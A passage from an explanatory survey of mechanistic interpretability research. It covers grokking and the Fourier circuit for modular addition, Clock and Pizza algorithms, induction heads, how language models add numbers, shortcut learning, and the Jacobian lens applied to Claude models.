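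cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22

and, in the same way, a sine of 0.97. These belong to the angle 102.9°, which is where 2 sits. Steps 3 and 4 produce these scores:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
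| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

At frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 2, scores only 0.38 more than its neighbours. But each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so these cancel in the sum, while the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. Adding frequencies matters more with modulus 113, where the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

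The calculation is the same whether or not the pair 5 and 4 was in the training data. Each number comes first in about 34 training pairs, which is evidently enough for training to place it on the circles. Once all the numbers are in place, the rule works for every pair.

### Evidence from inside the network

Correct answers could not show that the network used this procedure, because any correct procedure gives the same answers. Nanda and colleagues therefore looked for it in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the token table. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and later parts of the network used five of those. Ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies) accounted for nearly everything in the weights that lead from neurons to scores. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded almost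 entirely to a single frequency.

When the researchers deleted any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss got much worse, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts the explanation left out had been slightly harming the network's performance. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

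### How the rule formed

Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to measure how far the rule had developed at earlier stages of the same training run. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually before a sudden change in behaviour. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the network's scores, and it shows how well the rule would do on its own. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Removing them raises the loss a lot if the network relies on the rule, but very little if it has memorised its answers, because the memorised information is spread over many frequencies.

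| Epochs | Phase | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the training and test losses barely changed for 8,000 epochs, but the network was moving from memorised answers to the rule, even on pairs it already got right. Test accuracy rose late because the memorised part was still contributing to the scores, and its contribution was wrong on unseen pairs. Once training had removed most of the memorised part, the rule determined the answer.

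The network's steady progress in one direction counts against an earlier suggestion that grokking happens when a network moves at random among equally good solutions until it reaches one that generalises. But researchers could not have used the measures to forecast the result, because calculating them requires the frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a transition will come.

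### Why training leaves the memorised answers behind

The network already got every training pair right after memorisation, so it is not obvious what pushed it any further. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute it to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With weight decay, training minimises

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

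where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Even when every answer is right, a higher score for the right answer still lowers the prediction loss a little, because the probability moves closer to 1. Higher scores take larger weights, though, and larger weights cost more. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. If the rule is more efficient than memorisation, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the memorised answers.

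For the delay to occur, the rule must be slower to learn than memorisation as well as more efficient. The researchers checked this in a simulation with two ready-made lookup tables, only one of which was right on the test data. Training set how strongly each table was used. Grokking appeared when the correct table was both more efficient and slower to learn. Test loss never fell when the correct table was less efficient, and there was no delay when it was learned as quickly as the other.

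They expected the rule to be more efficient because every extra training pair is one more thing to memorise, whereas the rule already covers it. To test this, they trained networks on random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done with images, so that the networks could only memorise. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach a given score, while networks that used the rule did not.

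It follows that below some critical amount of data, memorisation should be more efficient than the rule. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted something nobody had reported: a network that has already learned the rule should lose it if it continues training on a small enough part of the table. When they tested this, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, and the amount of data at which this happened was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory implies. They also thought that near the critical amount, a network might settle on a mixture of memorisation and the rule. At least six of 200 runs did, one of them with 83% test accuracy, though the theory allows this outcome without requiring it. Predictions made in advance are better evidence than an account fitted to known results, and this makes circuit efficiency the best-supported explanation of the modular-addition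 case.

This explanation is still incomplete, because Power and colleagues' best-known run used no weight decay. Varma and colleagues suppose that the training algorithm itself also tends to produce small weights, which would add to the effect of weight decay. That would fit with grokking being slower without weight decay, but they did not test the idea.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking by the overall size of the weights, without discussing circuits. Training loss is low whenever the weights are large enough, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with very large weights therefore fits its training data at once, but its weights take a long time to shrink into that range. Liu and colleagues used this explanation to induce grokking with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in tasks like modular addition. Varma and colleagues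 see no conflict here, since very large starting weights are one way of delaying the general solution. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, which are statistical models without neurons or layers. They suggest that it can happen wherever a search trades off error against complexity. On that view, researchers can learn little about neural networks in particular from the delay, whereas the rule the transformer finds is specific to it.

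These findings don't explain why the rule uses circles. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover waves just because they can represent modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for a simpler network with modulus 23 and no attention. Each neuron starts as a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest, with its input and output waves best aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron. A single neuron's output is still a noisy signal of the answer, but neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases, so their errors cancel when the network adds their outputs. The proofs use a simplified neuron that squares its input, and most of the experiments trained the network on the whole addition table.

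### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether every network learns the same algorithm for this task. They used modulus 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a version whose attention was fixed to weight every token equally. They named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the Clock, and the ordinary transformer seemed to use it. They proposed that the fixed-attention version used a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

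In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the point halfway between the positions of a and b, which lies inside the circle. In the example with modulus 7, 5 is at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°, so the midpoint is in the direction 231.4°. The MLP then doubles this angle to 462.9°, which is a full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. No step multiplies one input by the other. The score becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

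The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 5 + 1, because 5 and 1 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre, where points in different directions are close together. The network makes up for this weakness by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the Pizza network got 32.8% of pairs right, and with three it got 91.4%.

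When Zhong and colleagues moved from fixed to ordinary attention in steps, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at a higher attention setting. Many networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others used lines or twisted curves, which the researchers left for later study. The complete explanation therefore applies to only some of the networks that solve the problem.

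Later work has blurred the distinction between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in a Pizza network's scores, while the Pizza formula explained only 86%. Each neuron also responds weakly to twice its main frequency, which helps with exactly the pairs that the Pizza algorithm handles badly. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons by frequency and plotted each group's inputs for every pair. Both networks produced the same filled disc, as the Pizza algorithm would, whereas a Clock network should produce a ring. They concluded that the two designs learn one algorithm and that the Clock does not arise naturally.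 *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a common procedure in both, at a more abstract level. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a few regularly spaced candidates, and the network picks the candidate that the frequencies have in common.

If small changes in design lead to different algorithms, researchers may have to analyse every model from scratch. Otherwise, what they learn from one model should help with the next. The newer evidence favours the second possibility for circular networks, but part of the dispute is over what "the same algorithm" means. Everyone agrees on the circles and on the final comparison with each c, but not on how the network gets from two points to their sum. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

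### From an explanation to a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter test of whether an explanation is good, based on whether it can shorten a proof that the network works. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which is an easier task than modular addition. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it and copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

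There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them would prove how accurate it is, but this takes no understanding of how the network works and would be impossible for a larger model. A compact proof uses the explanation to cover many inputs at once. Anything the explanation doesn't cover must be bounded based on the worst case, so the accuracy the proof guarantees can be far below the true figure.

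| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The quality of the explanation clearly affected the guarantee. The shortest proof relies on the fact that some components of the network hardly vary with certain inputs. Without this fact, a proof of about the same length guaranteed only 34.9%. Some proofs also treat attention as depending only on the size of a number, which is nearly true. In networks where this was closer to true, proofs of equal length tended to give better guarantees.

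The main obstacle was small errors. Each simplification leaves out a little of what the network does. The resulting errors largely cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, which would be a serious problem in a network with dozens of layers.

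Yip and colleagues applied the method to modular addition, where earlier work had established the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how the neurons compute one from the other. They found that each neuron in a Pizza network acts like one thin rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of the rectangles approximates the area under the curve, which is the required cosine. The approximation is off by 3% to 5%. Although this is one of the best-understood networks in the field, they could prove from the explanation, without trying every pair, only that the error is at most 48% to 70%.

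### The distance to a language model

Nanda and colleagues' network has roughly 230,000 weights, and Kimi K3 has about ten million times as many. The smaller network also does a single task with a single circuit, and researchers can list all of its possible inputs. Its test pairs come from the same table as its training pairs, so the case doesn't test out-of-distribution generalisation. The researchers knew the right answer to every question and could recognise the trigonometry, whereas for most of what a language model does, nobody has a formula to look for. The analysis also took a great deal of manual work on measures that apply only to this task.

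The small network was also trained on each example 40,000 times, whereas a language model usually sees most of its text about once. Varma and colleagues add that a sharp transition requires a wide gap between a memorising circuit and a general one, with no circuits in between. A language model needs many circuits at once, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and they expect these to vary widely in efficiency and speed of learning.

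Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with seven billion parameters, using ten versions saved at regular intervals during training. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low. They then matched groups of memorised texts with similar test questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. Accuracy on the questions typically jumped some time after the model had memorised the matching texts. The jumps came at different times for different groups, and the delay was longer for texts the model had taken longer to learn.

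Like Kimi K3, OLMoE has experts in its layers. They also found that different texts took increasingly similar routes through these experts during this wait, although the loss was no longer falling. One would expect this if the model were replacing separate memories with shared procedures. The similarity of the routes closely tracked test performance.

However, this is grokking in a looser sense than Power and colleagues'. The model sees most text only once, so its loss can be low on text it has not yet reached. Li and colleagues count this as memorisation, though they acknowledge that earlier work might call it generalisation. They also grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which makes a jump in each group's accuracy almost inevitable. The delay and the change in routes are better evidence than the jump. But Li and colleagues did not work out what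 the experts compute, so they could not check, as Nanda and colleagues did using five known frequencies, whether a general rule was forming while the model still relied on memorised answers.

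## How language models copy and calculate

The small network that learned modular addition solved its one task with one rule. A language model has many tasks, and for each it may have learned a general rule, a large collection of special cases, or a mixture. Researchers have studied two abilities closely enough to compare these possibilities. They found a clear rule for copying repeated text, but they disagree about what they found for arithmetic.

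### A rule for copying

The name "Dursleys" splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". If the name occurs early in a text and "urs" then turns up again, a model can predict "leys" even if the name never appeared in its training data. It does this with an induction head, an attention head that continues any sequence of the form A B … A with B. The mechanism takes two attention steps, in different layers:

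1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at every position attends to the token just before and copies its identity into the residual stream. The stream at B now carries the information that A came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A computes a query that matches the key of any position marked as coming after A. It therefore attends to B, copies it, and raises the score of B as the next token.

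Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by giving models a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. Because the tokens were random, the models could not use memorised phrases to predict the second copy. A head counts as an induction head if, at each token in the second copy, it attends to the token that followed the same token in the first copy and makes the model more likely to predict it next.

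The rule applies whatever A and B are, so it works on names, code and nonsense unlike anything in training. It fails when a text stops repeating itself. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models became worse at predicting "Potter" after they acquired induction heads.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Induction heads appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which was about 1% to 2% of the way through training for the large models. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed roughly constant. At a difference of 0.4, the 500th token typically gets 1.5 times the probability of the 50th. Muşat, Pimentel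 and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

One-layer models showed no such jump, as expected if the second step needs the output of the first. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. For their largest models, however, they had no ablations and only about 15 training snapshots, so the evidence for those models was correlational.

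### Copying and learning a task from the prompt

On this evidence, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or looser versions that match similar tokens, might account for most in-context learning. Later work supports a narrower conclusion, mainly because researchers had used "in-context learning" for two different abilities: predicting later tokens better than earlier ones, and learning a task from examples in the prompt (few-shot learning).

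In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of up to seven billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task. To find these heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, which hides the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. If the right answer became more likely, the head was supplying information about the task.

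The same head can score highly on both tests, so Yin and Steinhardt removed heads of each type while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads harmed it a great deal. In most models, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Earlier ablation studies probably overstated how much induction heads contribute to few-shot accuracy, because some of the heads they removed did both jobs.

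Many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, which led Yin and Steinhardt to suggest that copying is a stepping stone. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model and leaving out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training text. The model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than that of a normally trained one. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying when the researchers checked early in training.

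They then tried 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". The altered model averaged 19.5% and the normal one 20.6%. When they made sure that no example shared the right answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal one 15.1%, so some of the normal model's earlier success had come from copying. Both models are weak, and the altered one still developed a few induction heads, but a model can evidently learn tasks from examples without the sudden arrival of strong copying.

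How much induction heads contribute also varies with the task and the architecture. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on artificial token sequences, removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a conventional model with one deepened during training by duplicating layers and one that runs the same layers twice. The latter two relied more on induction heads than the conventional model did, even for few-shot tasks, though function-vector heads remained important.

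### Two descriptions of addition

Arithmetic has general rules, so it is a good place to look for such rules in a model. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that language models instead use heuristics, which are partial rules that help on some inputs without computing the general solution.

The researchers studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching showed that a few attention heads move the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. This circuit accounted for 96% of the performance of the eight-billion-parameter Llama, and about 200 neurons per layer were enough to keep it working. One of these neurons fires on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range.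 Others fire when an operand is even or lies within some interval. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns like these. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of many answers, and the correct answer ends up with the highest score because it receives the most of these small increases.

To check that the patterns matter, Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one type and tested prompts that fit the pattern. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and by less on prompts that did not fit. They also looked at 50 sums that the model got wrong. The model had enough relevant neurons for these, but their combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker than on sums it got right. In Pythia, the heuristics built up gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier mechanism.

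Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a very different conclusion after studying GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that these models represent a number a by its size and by its position on four circles, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

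Here C is a matrix that places these nine quantities in the residual stream. The name comes from the helix traced by a point that moves steadily forward while going round a circle. To test the formula, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and patched in a representation of the right one. The real activation raised the right answer's score by 8.34, the activation rebuilt from the formula raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose compression of the activations to nine numbers raised it by 6.13.

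They proposed that the models add by rotation, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of period 10, for example, a model would add their angles, 216° and 324°. The total is 540°, or one and a half turns, which ends at the position of 5, the last digit of 95. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring both helices to the last token position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

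Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the same sum in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which features caused which others on a single prompt, and found two paths. One estimates the rough size of the sum. The other detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Neither path gives the exact answer alone, but together they do, because only one number close to the estimate ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It presumably learned that description from people's written explanations, separately from learning to add, so a model's account of its own method is poor evidence about the mechanism.

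### Whether the descriptions are compatible

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark, so a difference between models can't explain their disagreement. Much of it may come from describing the same mechanism at different levels. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10), one of the wave patterns that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J's neurons. This equals 1 when the sum ends in 5, 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and −1 when it ends in 0. With a high enough threshold, the neuron fires only for sums ending in 5, and someone who plotted its activity would call it a heuristic for that last digit. A neuron that takes its input from the circle of period 100 would look like a heuristic for a range of results. Claude's two paths are consistent with this account, since one supplies the last digit and the other the approximate size.

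The crudeness of single neurons is also consistent with a general rule. Neurons in the Pizza networks were crude too, but their sum came close to the required cosine. Similarly, schoolbook addition relies on a memorised table of digit sums, but it is general because of the way the entries combine.

The two accounts disagree mainly about how the model gets from two numbers to their sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the MLPs first compute the helix of the sum and later layers read it. Nikankin and colleagues describe many independent rules whose order does not matter. The evidence that order matters is fairly good in GPT-J, where neurons before layer 19 depend mostly on the separate numbers and later neurons depend mostly on the sum. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of cosines and sines that the Clock algorithm requires, and they allow that the algorithm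 may be one of several methods the model uses. When they replaced the important neurons' inputs with the waves they had fitted to those inputs, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

The models' accuracy also suggests that they use something less exact than an algorithm. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The evidence for a single general method is weaker still for other calculations. The helix did worse than the general-purpose compression on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, and Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it. The best interpretation is that these models share a general representation of numbers and process it with many approximate, partly specialised neurons.

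### Longer and unusual numbers

The descriptions matter because they imply different failures:

| Mechanism | Errors on short sums | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers | Any sum absent from training | Nearly always wrong, since there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers |
| Heuristics | Scattered, where the right answer gets too little support | Wrong where the learned ranges and patterns run out |
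| Helix | Mostly wrong by 10 or 100, with the last digit right | Wrong unless something else links the parts of each number |
| Schoolbook carrying | Occasional slips | Right at any length, apart from accumulating slips |

The helix's errors follow from its geometry. If the four circles counted equally, and each contributed the cosine of the angle between a candidate and the true sum, the right answer would score 4. An answer wrong by 1 would score only 1.12, because it is on the opposite side of the smallest circle. An answer wrong by 10 would score 3.81, since it differs only on the largest circle. An answer wrong by 100 would also score 4, so the model would have to rule it out from the number's size alone.

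All three teams used short numbers, so the last column goes beyond their evidence. GPT-J has single tokens for numbers up to 361, Pythia up to 557 and the Llama models up to 999. These models split longer numbers into several tokens and must carry between the parts when adding, a step that neither the helix nor the heuristics describe. GPT-J's representation of numbers already changes abruptly at 100. Other models, such as Google's Gemma 2, give every digit its own token. Nikankin and colleagues caution that analysing such models might lead to a different conclusion, because the human method also works digit by digit.

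### Memorised answers and reusable procedures

Another way to tell rules from special cases is to examine which training documents a model's answers depend on. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had been given more or less weight in training. They studied answers to simple mathematical problems and factual questions, using a sample of 2.5 billion training tokens.

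For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical questions, the influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the results of the intermediate steps. A document that influenced one problem tended to have a similar influence on other problems of the same type. Many of these documents demonstrated the procedure, for example with a formula or code. The sample was a small part of the training data, so the answers could have been elsewhere, but that would not explain why the same documents influenced problems with different numbers.

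Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked in the weights for a difference between memorised text and mechanisms shared across many texts. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights are shifted in a given direction. Averaged over the data, it is high for directions that help with many texts. It is low for directions that serve only one memorised passage, because shifting the weights along them has a large effect on that passage but little on the rest. Removing the low-curvature directions should therefore remove memorised text and keep the shared mechanisms.

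The edit sharply reduced word-for-word recitation, while logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a supplied text largely survived. Recall of facts without a text got worse, and so did arithmetic. Low average curvature shows that a direction is specialised, which is not the same as memorised. The number helix takes up only nine directions, and most text contains no sums, so the same edit could remove a fully general method of addition. The drop in arithmetic therefore does not establish that models do sums from memory, which would conflict with Ruis and colleagues' findings. Merullo and colleagues themselves describe arithmetic as relying on specialised directions, whether or not the model has memorised the particular sums.

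### Shortcuts through the context

A model may also fail to learn a general rule that it could have learned, because a simpler pattern fits the training data just as well. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, studied this with six-layer transformers that evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit. One model wrote out every step in a single growing text and could read all of it. The other, a recursive model, solved each subproblem in a separate context and passed back only the answer. Both were trained on the same calculations, each of which took at most 595 tokens to write out.

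| Length of calculation, relative to the training limit | Accuracy with the full text visible | Accuracy with separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5–2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The two models performed equally well within the training range, but on calculations twice as long, the model that saw the full text did little better than guessing a digit. Yang and colleagues prove that such a model can represent the recursive procedure with few extra resources, so lack of capacity doesn't explain the failure. They argue that training favours the simplest rule that fits, and that the full text allows more rules. Varma and colleagues used the same preference to explain grokking, but in that case the more efficient circuit happened to be the general one.

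To test whether models take such shortcuts, the researchers planted some. In one set of training examples, a value returned deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer. The full-text model scored 100% on new examples of this kind. When the researchers broke the link, its accuracy fell to 7.0%, and 92.7% of its answers were the planted value. The recursive model, which had no access to that value when it produced the final answer, scored 87.3%. Across six shortcuts, the full-text model followed the planted pattern 69.7% to 99.3% of the time.

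These are small models with unusually convenient shortcuts, and the recursive model needs someone to mark where each subproblem begins and ends. It also did worse on the longest calculations, some of which contained subproblems longer than any in training. Still, the results show that neither perfect accuracy on familiar inputs nor written-out working is good evidence that a model has learned the intended procedure.

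Larger models can fail to use relevant context even when they represent it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined three models with seven or eight billion parameters. The researchers gave the models prompts containing either a rule to follow or evidence to report, then isolated what attention heads carried from the rule or evidence to the rest of the text. When they blocked this contribution in cases where the model had reported the evidence correctly, only 10% to 17% of the answers still gave the right fact.

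The team then took real hallucinations, in which a model had contradicted the document it had been given, and strengthened the contribution at the point where the wrong fact began. At four times the normal strength, the share of continuations that gave the right fact rose from 28.8% to 57.5%, whereas adding a random vector of the same size gave 25.0%. In many of these cases, the information had reached the point where the model chose its next token, but other influences had outweighed it. Strengthening the contribution did not help when the model had broken a rule. In those cases the right token started much further behind its competitors, and even sixteen times the normal contribution never made it the model's first choice.

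## How one representation serves many tasks

A model generalises further if it can represent a concept once and use it in many later computations. Suppose a model has learned which state each of 1,000 cities is in, and ten facts about each of 50 states. If it can work out a city's state and then use that result to look up a fact about the state, these 1,500 facts let it answer 10,000 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" If it can't, it has to learn each answer separately and will fail on those missing from its training data.

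### Shared features and two-step recall

Lindsey and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose addition they had also traced with attribution graphs. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In the middle layers, the three graphs shared many features, including those for smallness and opposites. Features specific to one language mattered mainly near the input and the output, where they determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

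When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly answered "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" a more likely answer. When researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The step from state to capital therefore worked on whichever state it received. The researchers' graph of the model's computation also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model probably relied partly on a memorised association.

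### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested reuse on many more prompts and operations in newer Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They first needed a direction for each concept. For every word in the vocabulary, they calculated which change to an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say that word, either immediately or later in the text. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Each layer has its own matrix:

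J = E[∂h_final / ∂h_layer]

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, which is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final residual vector when one number of the residual vector at the chosen layer increases very slightly. E is an average over 1,000 prompts, over positions in each prompt, and over the same and later positions where the effect could appear. To read an activation h, the researchers compute

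lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

where W contains the output vector u of every vocabulary entry and norm is the usual rescaling. In effect, J replaces all the remaining layers, and the result is a ranked list of words. Leaving the rescaling aside, a word's score is u · (Jh). This equals j · h, where j = Jᵀu is the word's J-lens vector, a fixed direction at that layer.

The slopes are averaged across prompts because those from a single prompt would mix the general tendency to say a word with that prompt's particular use of the concept. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies the output vectors directly to earlier layers. It agrees closely with the J-lens in the last few layers but becomes less reliable further from the output, where the model may represent the same concept in a different direction.

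On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant". They found the amounts a and b of the two lens vectors j₁ and j₂ that best fitted the activation, then exchanged them:

h′ = h + (b − a)j₁ + (a − b)j₂

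The swap leaves everything perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged. It changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, similar swaps made the expected new answer rank first in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number of legs. If the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6", swapping the animals would insert the answer directly, and both swaps should work at the same depth.

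The lens also adds to the evidence that different languages share representations. On a Chinese prompt for the opposite of "small", it showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer from 大 (big) to 长 (long).

### The J-space

At any one position, only a few J-lens vectors are strongly active. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space at a layer as the set of all activations that can be written as

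c₁j₁ + c₂j₂ + … + c_k j_k, with every c at least 0

where the j's are any k lens vectors and k is small, usually no more than 25. This is a sparse nonnegative combination. Despite the name, the J-space is not a subspace in the sense of linear algebra. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its points and the negative of each point. Adding two J-space points can require 50 lens vectors, which is too many, and a negative amount of "France" is not allowed. Without these restrictions, the definition would exclude very little, because there are more vocabulary entries than dimensions and the lens vectors span most of the residual stream.

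The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the rest. To measure how much of a concept lies in each part, the researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. With 16 lens vectors, the J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance.

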